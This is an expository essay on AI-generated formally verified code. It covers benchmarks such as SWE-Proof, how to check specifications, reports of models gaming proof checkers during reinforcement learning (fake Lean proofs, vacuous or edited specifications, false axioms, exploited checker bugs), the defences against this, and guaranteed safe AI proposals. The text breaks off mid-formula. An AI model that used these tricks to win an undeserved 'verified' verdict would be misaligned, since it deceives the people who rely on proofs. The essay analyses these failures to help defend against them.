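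*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by automatically comparing each specification with a reference. In its 400 tasks, which cover C, Java, Rust and Python, the model writes a specification from an English request and must then prove that its code meets that specification.

There are two ways for such a specification to be too easy. Suppose the task is to average a list of numbers, and the request covers every list that isn't empty. A model could restrict its function to lists with one element, or it could promise only that the result is no larger than the largest number. The comparison therefore runs in opposite directions for the two parts:

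- required inputs → inputs the model's specification allows
- what the model's specification promises → required result

The first shortcut fails because a non-empty list can have more than one element. The second fails because a number can be below the maximum without being the average. Qian and colleagues found that the models' own specifications remained a major bottleneck, and that a more sophisticated specification didn't necessarily lead to more successful proofs. This is unsurprising, since a stronger specification leaves more to prove.

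### SWE-Proof and the missing part of a histogram

These are all small, self-contained tasks, but programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), eight of whose twelve authors work at AWS, extends the question to such changes. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, each with the human-written fix and hidden tests for judging new fixes. For each problem, the researchers had language models build a formal specification, a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can handle, and a proof.

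One problem concerns Matplotlib, a library that draws charts. It sometimes cut off part of a histogram drawn as an outline, because it calculated the chart's size from a simplified set of points to save computation. Suppose the outline has the points (0, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 1). If the simplified set leaves out (1, 4), the chart reaches a height of only 1 and cuts off the peak.

The specification concerns a function that receives the list of points and returns the edges of a box: left, right, bottom and top. It requires, for a list that isn't empty, that

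- every point lies within the box
- each of the four edges touches at least one point

The only box that qualifies for the three points above runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 0 to 4 vertically. Without the second condition, a box a million units wide would satisfy the specification, and the histogram would shrink to a dot.

The new code calls an older function that selects the points, and that function may call many others. Proving them all correct would be impractical, so Ma and colleagues add an *axiom*, a formally stated assumption, for each older function the fix uses. Here the axiom is that the selecting function, when set to keep every point, returns exactly the original points in their original order. The new code calls the function with that setting, goes through the points one at a time and widens the box whenever a point lies outside. With the axiom, Lean accepts a proof that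 the final box meets the specification. No such proof exists for the old code, because it uses simplified points.

### How Ma and colleagues check a specification

A faulty specification would ruin the experiment, so each problem had to pass a series of checks, which the paper calls gates. Some are mechanical:

- The correct code must verify, and the old, buggy code must not.
- Small deliberate errors in the correct code, such as a reversed comparison, must almost always make verification fail.
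- The proof may not contain any of the known shortcuts that switch off checking.
- The human fix must pass the original tests.

In the other gates, language models try to break what the first models built. They look for correct code that the specification would reject and wrong code that it would accept. In the Matplotlib case, a program that always returns an enormous box would show that the second condition was missing. The models also run the older functions on difficult inputs to look for violations of an axiom, and a single violation is enough to reject the axiom. Another gate runs a Python copy of the verified code alongside the real repository code on at least 100,000 inputs and reports any difference. The last gate checks that the specification doesn't reveal the fix.

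The models that built the specifications had a big advantage because they could access the human fix, the buggy code and the tests. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ma and colleagues then tested, had access to neither the human fix nor the hidden tests.

The same method worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose changes are about ten times as long. In 22 of the 24 failures, the change had no effect that a specification of inputs and outputs could capture. Most of these 22 changes only renamed or moved code. Programmers do a lot of such work, and this kind of proof doesn't help with it.

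### What a correct specification was worth

Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 problems with different kinds of help. When that help included a verifier, they repeated the experiment with each of three verifiers: Nagini, which checks a typed form of Python; Velvet, which is built on Lean; and Lean itself. The table gives the averages. Its two columns come from separate runs.

| What Claude had besides the problem report | Fix passed the hidden tests | Fix passed, with verified code that matches it |
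|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | – |
| A verifier, for use with its own specification | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | – |
| Those names and a verifier, for use with its own specification | – | 91.1% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% | 94.2% |

A correct specification reduced the share of unsolved problems from 15 percent to 5 percent. The specification also identified which functions Claude had to change, but giving Claude only the names of those functions produced 3.2 points of the 10-point improvement. When Claude wrote its own specification, the verifier did not improve the results, although Claude proved its code correct almost as often as the code passed the tests.

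To find out why, Ma and colleagues had Claude write specifications separately and asked three language-model auditors to judge them. Only 56 percent passed. The most common fault, which the paper calls a lack of faithfulness, was covering too few of the functions involved. It occurred in 42.5 percent of cases. For example, if a bug affects both the function that reads dates and the one that prints them, Claude might specify the first correctly but place no requirements on the second. About 13 percent of the specifications would have rejected correct code, and fewer than 4 percent would have accepted incorrect code for a function they covered.

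The fourth row of the table fits this explanation. When Claude was given the names of the functions that mattered, it scored about 3 points higher if it also wrote and proved its own specification, even under stricter scoring. The difference is only about 15 problems, so it may be chance. If it is real, an agent's self-written specifications would be considerably more useful when a developer points it to the right parts of a program.

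Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications Claude wrote while working on fixes. The specifications failed the audit for 92.3 percent of the unsolved problems and 50.5 percent of the solved ones. Claude solved about 424 of 500 problems, so roughly 210 of the solved problems and 6 of the 76 unsolved ones had specifications that passed. Claude had therefore solved about 97 percent of the problems whose specifications passed and about 75 percent of those whose specifications failed. A company could use such an audit to decide which fixes need careful human review, provided that the audit works as well when nobody knows the right answer yet.

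### Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

The experiment also measured how far ordinary tests can be trusted. For each of the 425 fixes that passed the hidden tests without any help, an auditor tried to write a new test that the human fix passes and Claude's fails. It succeeded for 134 of them, or 32 percent. The paper reports this as 26.8 percent, or about a quarter, of the fixes that passed, but 26.8 percent is the share of all 500 problems.

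Some of these 134 fixes may be acceptable, because the auditor treated the human fix as the right answer, and a short problem report often allows more than one reasonable behaviour in unusual cases. Even so, a test suite that misses this many differences is a weak basis for trusting code.

Ma and colleagues also gave Claude correct specifications in structured English instead of logic. This produced the highest score on the hidden tests, 97.8 percent, but only 80 percent of the problems passed the auditor's check for differences between Claude's fixes and the human ones. With formal specifications, verification lowered the score by less than one point. They conclude that only formal specifications close the gap. The results give that conclusion some support, but the two groups faced different checks. The formal group had to satisfy a specification, and a fix could do so yet still differ from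 the human fix wherever the specification leaves the behaviour open. A fair comparison would require the same auditor to examine both groups.

### What remains unproved in SWE-Proof

The central claim of SWE-Proof has this form:

(the formal code meets the specification, given the axioms) AND (the Python fix behaves like the formal code) → the fix passes the hidden tests

A proof checker or solver establishes only that the formal code meets the specification, given the axioms. The rest depends on tests and on the judgement of language models, and Ma and colleagues say that their claim "is not a proof".

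The first weakness is the translation. A website or a chart library runs the Python code, but the proof is about a version of it in another language. In the Matplotlib example, the formal code uses exact fractions, while Python uses rounded numbers and a special value, "not a number", that often marks missing data. No fraction corresponds to that value, so the proof can't cover a chart with a gap in its data. In 99.3 percent of the cases they considered, the three judges agreed that Claude's Python fix matched its verified code. For Velvet and Lean, the check on 100,000 inputs relies on a language model's further translation back into Python, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link.

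The axioms could also be false. If Matplotlib's selecting function dropped a point in some rare case even when set to keep everything, the proof would stay valid but the chart would lose its peak. Random tests of that function make this unlikely, but they have the same limits as AWS's nightly tests of Cedar.

SWE-Proof also inherits the defects of SWE-bench. Earlier audits had shown that many of SWE-bench's tests are too weak to tell a real fix from a superficial one. A model may also have memorized some of the fixes in training, since they have been public for years. The specifications are partly based on the tests, because their builders had to tighten any specification that code could meet while still failing a test. If a test requires a detail that is missing from the problem report, the specification will require it too. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from giving the model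 information that no programmer could have found in the report.

The proofs are still valid for every input that the specification allows. But these fixes don't come with the same kind of guarantee as the IAM engine, although a company that read "formally verified" on one of them might expect it. The IAM engine's proof is about the code that AWS compiles and runs, though it relies on the compiler. SWE-Proof relies on a language model to connect the proof to the code that runs.

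### The cost of proofs and the cost of specifications

Proofs now take much less work to write. Fan and colleagues put the work of verifying AWS's authorization engine at four expert person-years. In about a week, Claude wrote nearly three times as many lines for zlib as the IAM team wrote of specification and proof combined. Line counts are a crude measure, since an AI's proof may be far longer than necessary. The extra length matters less than it would in ordinary code, though, because nobody has to read the proof.

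Maintenance may also take less work. The IAM team had to write proofs that would survive changes to the code. ImperialViolet (2026), which describes an experiment in building a decompressor for the newer Zstandard format in Lean, suggests that language models could make this much less important. In Lean, any accepted proof of a theorem is as good as any other, so a model can replace a broken proof with a new one. The experiment was small, and a complicated proof can still make the checker run out of memory.

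Researchers agree less about how hard specifications are to write. De Moura thinks they are easier to write than fast code, and suggests a shortcut in which a person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then proves that a fast program gives the same results. AWS did this for wildcard matching in the IAM engine. Yang and colleagues believe that a precise specification often takes more effort than the proof. Their experts needed several weeks of combined work for 164 small problems.

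The successful projects all had something to compare a specification with. The IAM team had the old engine, Morrison had the C version of zlib with its tests, and Ma and colleagues had 500 finished fixes. An AI model can make such comparisons easily, so companies that translate or repair existing software stand to gain the most. Nearly half of Claude's specifications failed when it had only a problem report, and many requests for new software are less precise than a bug report for existing code.

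Someone also has to read the specification, which can take as much work as the proof saves. The average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 14 lines. The specification in the Matplotlib box is about as long and harder for most programmers to understand, so a reviewer might do better to read the fix. For zlib, however, a reviewer can read a four-line theorem instead of an entire compression library.

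## Code authors that optimize against the checker

AWS's proofs allow for hostile people. The proof about the IAM engine covers any request an attacker might send, and the isolation theorems cover any guest program. But the attacker supplies only an input. AWS's engineers chose the program P, the specification S and the proof, and they wanted the result to mean something:

for the chosen P and S, and for every input x, P(x) meets S

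An AI model that delivers code with a proof chooses P and the proof itself, and sometimes S as well. If someone has trained or prompted it to obtain the verdict "verified", it is in effect searching for

any P and proof, and perhaps any S, that the checker accepts

When the model may choose the specification S, it can easily pass the checker by writing a vacuous one that any program satisfies. The IAM team looked for mistakes in its own specification. Training that rewards only acceptance by the checker gives a model no incentive to do the same, and it favours any mistake that makes a proof easier.

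### Four routes to an undeserved "verified"

Suppose a shop wants a program that sorts a list of prices, and its specification says only that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing can be out of order, and the proof takes one line. The checker is right to accept it. Adding conditions one at a time shows how much the shop left out:

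| What the specification requires | A program that meets it | Its output for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered output | Returns an empty list | [] |
| The same, plus the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same, plus the same set of values | Drops duplicates, then fills the gaps with the smallest value | [1, 1, 2] |
| Ordered output in which every value occurs as often as in the input | Has to sort | [1, 2, 2] |

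Under the last specification, each list of prices has exactly one correct output, so no wrong answer can pass.

Exploiting a weak specification is one of four routes. The other three could get a program accepted under the good specification even if it returned the list unsorted:

- The author can switch the checker off with an unproved assumption. Verification languages let programmers assume a statement so that they can prove it later. Anything follows from a false statement, including that an unsorted list is sorted.
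- The author can change the specification, for example by adding a requirement that the input is already in order.
- The author can rely on a fault that the proof doesn't cover. A bug in the checker may let a false proof through, or a valid proof may concern a program that a faulty compiler or runtime then runs incorrectly.

### What models have done

Some of these tricks appeared in the vericoding experiments. Bursuc and colleagues blocked models from disabling the checker with a false assumption and from replacing a specification's requirements with "true". They also prepared for a more cunning trick that no model tried: opening a comment in one part of the file and closing it in another, so that the checker ignores the specification in between.

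Those models were off-the-shelf and hadn't been trained on the checker's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, the checker scores them, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose one attempt in eight passes and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 1/8, so the successful attempt scores 7/8 above it, regardless of how it passed, and each failure scores 1/8 below.

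In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained a small model this way on programming exercises in Dafny. Its average score on exercises held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so the score isn't a success rate. Tan read the model's answers to five of these exercises at successive stages of training and found that they had become short and repetitive. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another defined a function for the remaining area of a farm and required the program to return that function's value, so the model called the function.

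Only the first of these programs would disappoint a user. The farm program gives the right answer, although it defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to teach the model to work out the calculation. Five exercises are too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, hard enough and not too revealing. On these, the small model's score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A larger model, which had up to four attempts and the verifier's error messages, solved 5.4 percent of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1 percent after. (The thesis's abstract gives a rise from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, but the 9.7 appears to be the small model's single-attempt score.) Proofs can therefore be a useful training signal once someone has removed the worst specifications.

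The clearest measurements come from mathematics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a large model at the Chinese company Meituan to prove theorems in Lean. Around the 80th training step, its pass rate suddenly shot up. The reward required Lean to accept the file and the theorem to be unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The researchers wrote a stricter check that inspects the structure of the whole file, resumed training from step 80 with that check in the reward, and compared the two models on 1,024 theorems:

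| Proofs that pass | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The rest of the file also contains no cheating | 286 | 499 |

Under the faulty reward, 713 of the 999 apparently valid proofs (71 percent) were fake. The tricks fell into nine groups, including adding false assumptions and redefining a concept in the theorem. After sixteen training steps with the repaired reward, the model produced far more genuine proofs, but 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks still contained cheating.

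*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports something similar for proofs about programs. The most common form of cheating was to change the specification, for instance by turning something the program should guarantee into something it may assume. Small models were especially prone to this, and training without a filter for such proofs made models cheat more and more.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, by contrast, Kim (2026) found no systematic gaming when GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean and proved them in a single step, even with prompts designed to encourage gaming. The models tended to report failure instead. When Kim separated translation from proof, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms during the proof. Comparing the proof with its earlier translation could reveal this. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated some premises at the start, and its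 later work was consistent with those errors, so the same comparison didn't reveal them. Kim tested finished models without training them on Lean's verdicts, so the results are compatible with Meituan's. Together, the two sets of results suggest that gaming grows mainly where training rewards it.

### Accident and strategy

A specification can be weak without anyone having tried to cheat. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were mechanically confirmed as faults, such as false theorems or contradictory premises. One problem's premises could never all be true, so any conclusion followed from them. The people who wrote these problems had nothing to gain from the faults. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a case study of an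 AI agent that verified related Rust programs, also found weakened specifications hidden behind assumptions, which the verifier still reported as verified. A hurried engineer might write similar specifications.

In one borderline case, a bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 let a command called "apply?" report success although Lean's kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, and they conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the command's normal purpose is to search for a useful theorem, and a model could trigger the bug while using it for that.

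Meituan's results are stronger evidence because the fakes multiplied under the faulty reward and declined after the reward was repaired. Training selected for the fakes, which doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. Tan's first run called the verifier about 200,000 times, so a trick that came up by chance once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared about 20 times, and training would have reinforced it each time.

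None of these experiments shows a model deliberately hiding a harmful program behind a valid proof. But selection alone is enough to undermine checks that work well against accidents. Accidental errors are scattered widely, so a check with broad coverage catches most of them, but selection favours the errors it misses.

### Why a good checker can ignore motives

Computer scientists designed proof checking for authors they didn't trust. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described *proof-carrying code*, which lets an operating system run a stranger's program at full speed inside its most privileged part. One use was a packet filter, a small program that decides which network messages an application receives. It works in four steps:

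1. The owner of the operating system publishes a safety rule, for example that a filter may read only the current message and write only to its own small area of memory.
2. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The operating system works out for itself, from the program it received and the rule, which formula must be true for the program to be safe.
4. It checks that the proof establishes this formula, and then runs the program.

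If someone alters the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the rule. The stranger who sent the program has to find the proof, while the operating system only has to check it, which is easier.

The guarantee is

the checker accepts P with a proof for S → P meets S

Like the isolation theorems, the guarantee that an accepted program meets its specification S holds no matter who wrote the program. A malicious author can only choose among the programs that meet S. Under the full specification for sorting, every accepted program sorts the prices correctly. *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to checking Lean proofs, explains that a correct checker limited to Lean's three official axioms should never accept a proof of a false statement, whatever file it receives.

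On this view, a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's good intentions, and pressure to get proofs accepted is even welcome. If only genuine proofs are rewarded, the pressure leads a model to produce genuine proofs, possibly including some that no person would have had the patience to write.

I find this argument convincing, provided that the checker is sound and the specification stays fixed and rules out every program that people would object to. The available defences protect some of these conditions much better than others.

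### Locking the specification and auditing the axioms

The simplest defence is to stop the author from editing the specification. *LLM2Cert* (2026) stores a hash of the theorem, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and rejects any proof whose theorem has a different hash. *h1* (2026), which describes another AI prover, rechecks the theorem statement every round.

Meituan's results show that locking only the theorem achieves little. Of the 717 bad files that Lean accepted, the comparison of theorems caught 4. In the other 713, the theorem was unchanged and the cheating was elsewhere. If the shop locks the sentence "the output is ordered" but lets the author define "ordered", the author can define it as true of every list. The shop therefore has to lock every definition the specification depends on. *Adversarial inputs* warns of authors who redefine something so deep in the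 file that no reviewer will look at it.

Unproved assumptions are easier to find. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and both LLM2Cert and h1 accept only the three official axioms. h1 also rejects finished proofs that use a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, bugs in that compiler have led to proofs of false statements. For Verus, *TLA-Verus* (2026) compares the model's file with the original task and rejects any assumption or unchecked function the model added.

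A proof about software is harder to audit when it needs further axioms, such as those the IAM team assumed about Java's library or those SWE-Proof assumes about older functions. A tool can list these axioms, but someone still has to check whether they are true. If the model is allowed to propose its own, a false axiom that makes the proof easier could slip in among dozens of sensible ones. It is safer to settle the axioms in advance, along with the specification.

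A checker that accepts only what a short list permits is stronger than one that blocks known tricks one by one. Meituan's researchers identified their nine groups of tricks by studying a model that had already learned to cheat, and the next model may find a tenth. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore proposes attacking a checker with generated inputs before using it to train a model. Models also need an acceptable way to fail. LLM2Cert lets a model report exactly what stopped it, or submit a counterexample that another program then tests.

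### Checking the checker

A second, independent checker helps against bugs in the first, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes such a checker for Lean and explains that ordinary testing isn't enough, because bugs that let false proofs through are rare and generally sit in places where the developer never thought to test. A model optimizing to get proofs accepted is more likely than an ordinary user to end up in such places.

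Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator for checking proofs whose author may try to fool the checker. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, because building a Lean file can run its author's code. It then exports the result and, outside the sandbox, confirms that the theorem matches the trusted one and checks the proof again. Users can also turn on a second checker, written in Rust, according to the tool's package page. Lean's language reference recommends this level of protection for prize competitions, proof marketplaces and "unaligned AI". A lighter tool, lean4checker, is meaningful only if nobody who wrote an imported library is "very cunningly malicious", according to another edition of the reference.

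Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator doesn't address faults like the "apply?" bug. That seems too pessimistic, since the bug kept the theorem from reaching the kernel, and comparator runs the exported proof through the kernel again. But every checker would accept the program that returns an empty list. According to Lean's reference, comparator's verdict is meaningful only if the theorem in the trusted file is correct and the sandbox is safe.

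### Testing the specification with wrong programs

Engineers can test a specification by checking programs that should fail against it, such as the slightly altered programs that Ma and colleagues used for SWE-Proof.

Adding small errors to a correct program is a poor way to simulate an author who is looking for a shortcut. Suppose the shop tests its first specification, which demands only ordered output, by reversing a comparison in a correct sorting program. The program now sorts from high to low, so the verifier rejects it and the specification appears to work. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, but it differs from a correct sorting program by more than one small error, so this kind of test may never try it.

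SWE-Proof's auditors, which write wrong programs from scratch, are a better test. The shop could also train or prompt a model to meet its specification with the least effort. If an empty list passed, the shop would know what to repair. Tan's first training run did this by accident, since each constant answer that passed pointed to a bad specification. The method can prove that a specification is weak, but if it finds no flaw, a better search still might.

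Having different authors write the specification and the code removes the most direct incentive to write a vacuous specification. Suppose one model writes both, and it can prove a meaningful specification in 30 percent of attempts and a vacuous one, such as "the output can be anything", every time. If each accepted proof scores 1, the vacuous specification's average score is more than three times as high. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing code, gives vacuous specifications a score of zero for this reason. Incomplete specifications such as "the output is ordered" may still get through, so SpecRL also uses tests to reward more complete ones.

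Separate authors can still make the same mistake, especially if both are language models that learned from similar data. A separate author for the code also would not have corrected DeepSeek-R1's mistranslated premises, because the later proof was consistent with them. The specification needs an author or reviewer who knows what the shop wants and gains nothing from an easy proof.

### Which failures return to the specification

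*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* distinguishes tampering with an evaluation from exploiting what the verifier counts as correct. That 2026 paper is about reasoning tasks in general, but its distinction separates the failures that better checking can remove from those that it can't:

| Failure | What removes it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An added assumption | A fixed list of permitted axioms | Whether the permitted axioms are true |
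| A changed specification | A lock on the specification and all its definitions | Whether the locked version is the right one |
| A bug in the checker | A second, independent checker | Little, unless both share the bug |
| A fault in unproved code | Proofs about that code, or isolation of the program | Whether the remaining assumptions hold |
| A weak specification | A better specification | What the program is for |

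A program can detect an added assumption or a changed definition without understanding what the software is for. With enough engineering, these failures could become very rare, and companies that accept AI-written proofs have no good excuse for not preventing them.

A weak specification is different because its formula can look fine. "The answer is not negative" isn't vacuous, since it excludes every negative number, and it might be exactly what someone wants for another task. Even the full sorting specification doesn't cover speed, so a malicious author could supply a program that takes an hour on one particular competitor's price list and still prove that it sorts correctly. As checkers improve, weak specifications will probably account for a growing share of the remaining gaming, because they will be the easiest route left.

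AWS is well placed to use code from untrusted authors where years of use have already tested its specification. It could ask a model for a faster version of the IAM engine's wildcard matcher, lock the existing Dafny specification and the assumptions about Java, and accept any version that passes the verifier. The model's motives would not affect whether the new matcher gives the right answers. AWS would still have to measure the matcher's speed on patterns that a hostile author might have chosen to slow it down.

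## The guaranteed safe AI proposals tested against the AWS record

Some researchers propose that an AI system should be allowed to act only after a computer has checked a proof that the action won't hurt anyone, or that the risk stays below an agreed limit. Such a proof needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. AWS's proofs describe programs and processors but nothing outside them, so its record can only partly support these proposals.

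### A proof before every dangerous action

In proof-carrying code, a program must come with a proof of its safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the same check into physical devices. A graphics processor would run only programs with such a proof, and a "provable contract" in tamper-resistant hardware would check that a formal rule is met before letting a drone fly or a laboratory machine start.

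In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all four checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about large language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They would let a neural network learn a task and then have AI tools turn what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. People would still write the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they hoped that AI would soon find the proofs, and Claude's proof for the zlib library suggests they were right about that part. Converting a powerful network into readable code is much less certain to work.

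### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine this proposal with several related ones. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

- The world model predicts what an AI's output would do to its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
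- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier has to approve the AI's output before it takes effect. As with AWS's gate for agents, nobody has to understand the AI itself. The proposals add a world model. A sorting program's specification only relates inputs to outputs, but a requirement such as "nobody gets hurt" concerns what happens after the output, so the verifier also needs a description of how the output affects the world.

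In the paper's formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions for what happens next. Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a data centre. If engineers know that a fan setting has a 99 percent chance of keeping the temperature below 50 degrees, the model can return a single distribution. If they know only that the chance is between 98 and 99.9 percent, the set contains every distribution in that range, and the verifier must assume the worst case, 98 percent.

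Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. AWS's IAM engine, which they don't discuss, would rank high on their scales:

| Part | A low level | A high level | AWS's IAM engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics | Arguably 5, which means that the specification must hold in every possible world |
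| Specification (0–7) | 2: plain English that an AI interprets | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3 to 6: written by hand for one function |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a guaranteed limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | 9, for the code in Dafny |

The engine easily gets a high grade for its world model because its specification doesn't cover the outside world, so the model only has to describe the computer that runs it. A household robot can't reach level 5 this way, because people care about what it does to the household and its specification has to cover that.

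The separate grades can also mislead, because a level 9 proof based on a level 1 world model shows only that the AI is safe inside a simulator that nobody understands.

### Who appeals to AWS

Neither paper uses AWS as evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the seL4 operating-system core and praise Dafny, the language in which AWS was then rebuilding its IAM engine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's 16 co-authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which cites seL4 and HACMS, the military research programme that Kathleen Fisher led. Ammann says HACMS showed that formal methods could eliminate all exploitable bugs. This claim is too strong, because even seL4's proofs rely on assumptions about hardware.

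Byron Cook draws conclusions about AI from AWS's record, but his examples are access policies, company rulebooks and agents' commands, which need little or no model of the physical world. So readers who take AWS's successes as evidence that guaranteed safe AI will work are drawing that inference themselves.

The proposals have some public funding. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Ammann reported in a post in early 2025 that the programme was paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. This work is preparatory, and one supporter who answered critics under the post agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought it unfair to expect them less than a year after the paper.

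### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes and answers, argues that a guarantee can apply only to a simplified picture of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. AWS's proofs also apply only to a simplified picture of the world.

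Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data such a model needs. Even with a perfect theory of how the body reacts to a virus, no one could predict a particular person's reaction without knowing that person's current state. He expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover short periods at best. He asks how buyers would know that the machine they receive is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

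Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for the kind of randomised testing that AWS uses on ShardStore and Cedar. He is not hostile to formal methods, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he says of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

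His other objections concern the AI itself. He considers the billions of numbers in a language model impossible to reason about with today's verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require reasoning about them, since the proof concerns the output and its predicted effects. This answers the objection well, but is less help to Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to replace neural networks with verified code. Hatfield-Dodds expects such code to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which would give companies a strong reason to keep using the unverified network.

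### How much a proof can lower the risk

Hatfield-Dodds's point about moving the problem can be put as simple arithmetic. Let ε (epsilon) be an upper limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and let δ (delta) be the chance that the model is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

The verifier's work determines ε. It has no effect on δ. Suppose a proof limits ε to one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters:

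| Change | ε | δ | Limit on the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.000000001 | 0.01 | 0.010000001 |
| A proof a thousand times stronger | 0.000000000001 | 0.01 | 0.010000000001 |
| A model ten times more reliable | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.001000001 |

The stronger proof makes almost no difference. If someone advertises the system as having a one-in-a-billion risk, the true upper limit on that risk may be ten million times higher.

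The original proof is still useful. If the AI would otherwise have caused harm in 5 percent of cases even with a correct model, the proof has lowered the limit from 6 percent to 1 percent. A wrong model also may not lead to harm. If only one error in ten does, the risk is about one in a thousand. But once a proof has made ε small, only a better model or better protection against its errors can lower the total risk much further.

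Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a similar formula for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has at most a chance d of being wrong at each of n steps, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe according to the model, the system stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − d)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose d is one in 10,000 and the AI acts once an hour. The guarantee is 99.8 percent over a day but falls to about 42 percent over a year of 8,760 hours, which gives some support to Dickson's suspicion that guarantees will be short. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful, because the owner can renew the proof regularly and shut the system down if the renewal fails. Renewal helps only if the owner also uses the interval to check the model against what happened, because proving the same claim from the same model every day for a year doesn't change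 the risk over that year.

It is also hard to know δ. In the IAM project, AWS could measure the closest equivalent, which was the chance that the specification differed from the old engine's behavior. The final version agreed with the old engine on a quadrillion live requests. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of disagreement is very probably below three in a quadrillion, as long as later requests resemble the earlier ones. At a billion requests per second, even this rate would allow a disagreement about every four days. Nobody can test a pandemic or climate model on a quadrillion cases, so the δ in a guarantee about either would be largely a matter of expert opinion.

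### Models that are vague but true

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that a world model can leave a great deal unspecified as long as everything it does specify is true. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Researchers call this a *sound overapproximation*, because the model allows for everything that can really happen and probably for much that can't. If the AI is safe in every case the model allows, it is also safe in the real one. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which answers part of Dickson's objection.

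The price is that a vague model makes the verifier reject more. Take one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a robot that helps people at home. Suppose that it moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop, and that it must never be moving when it touches someone. If v is the fastest that a person can approach, the robot has to start braking when the person is

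(1 + v) × 0.5

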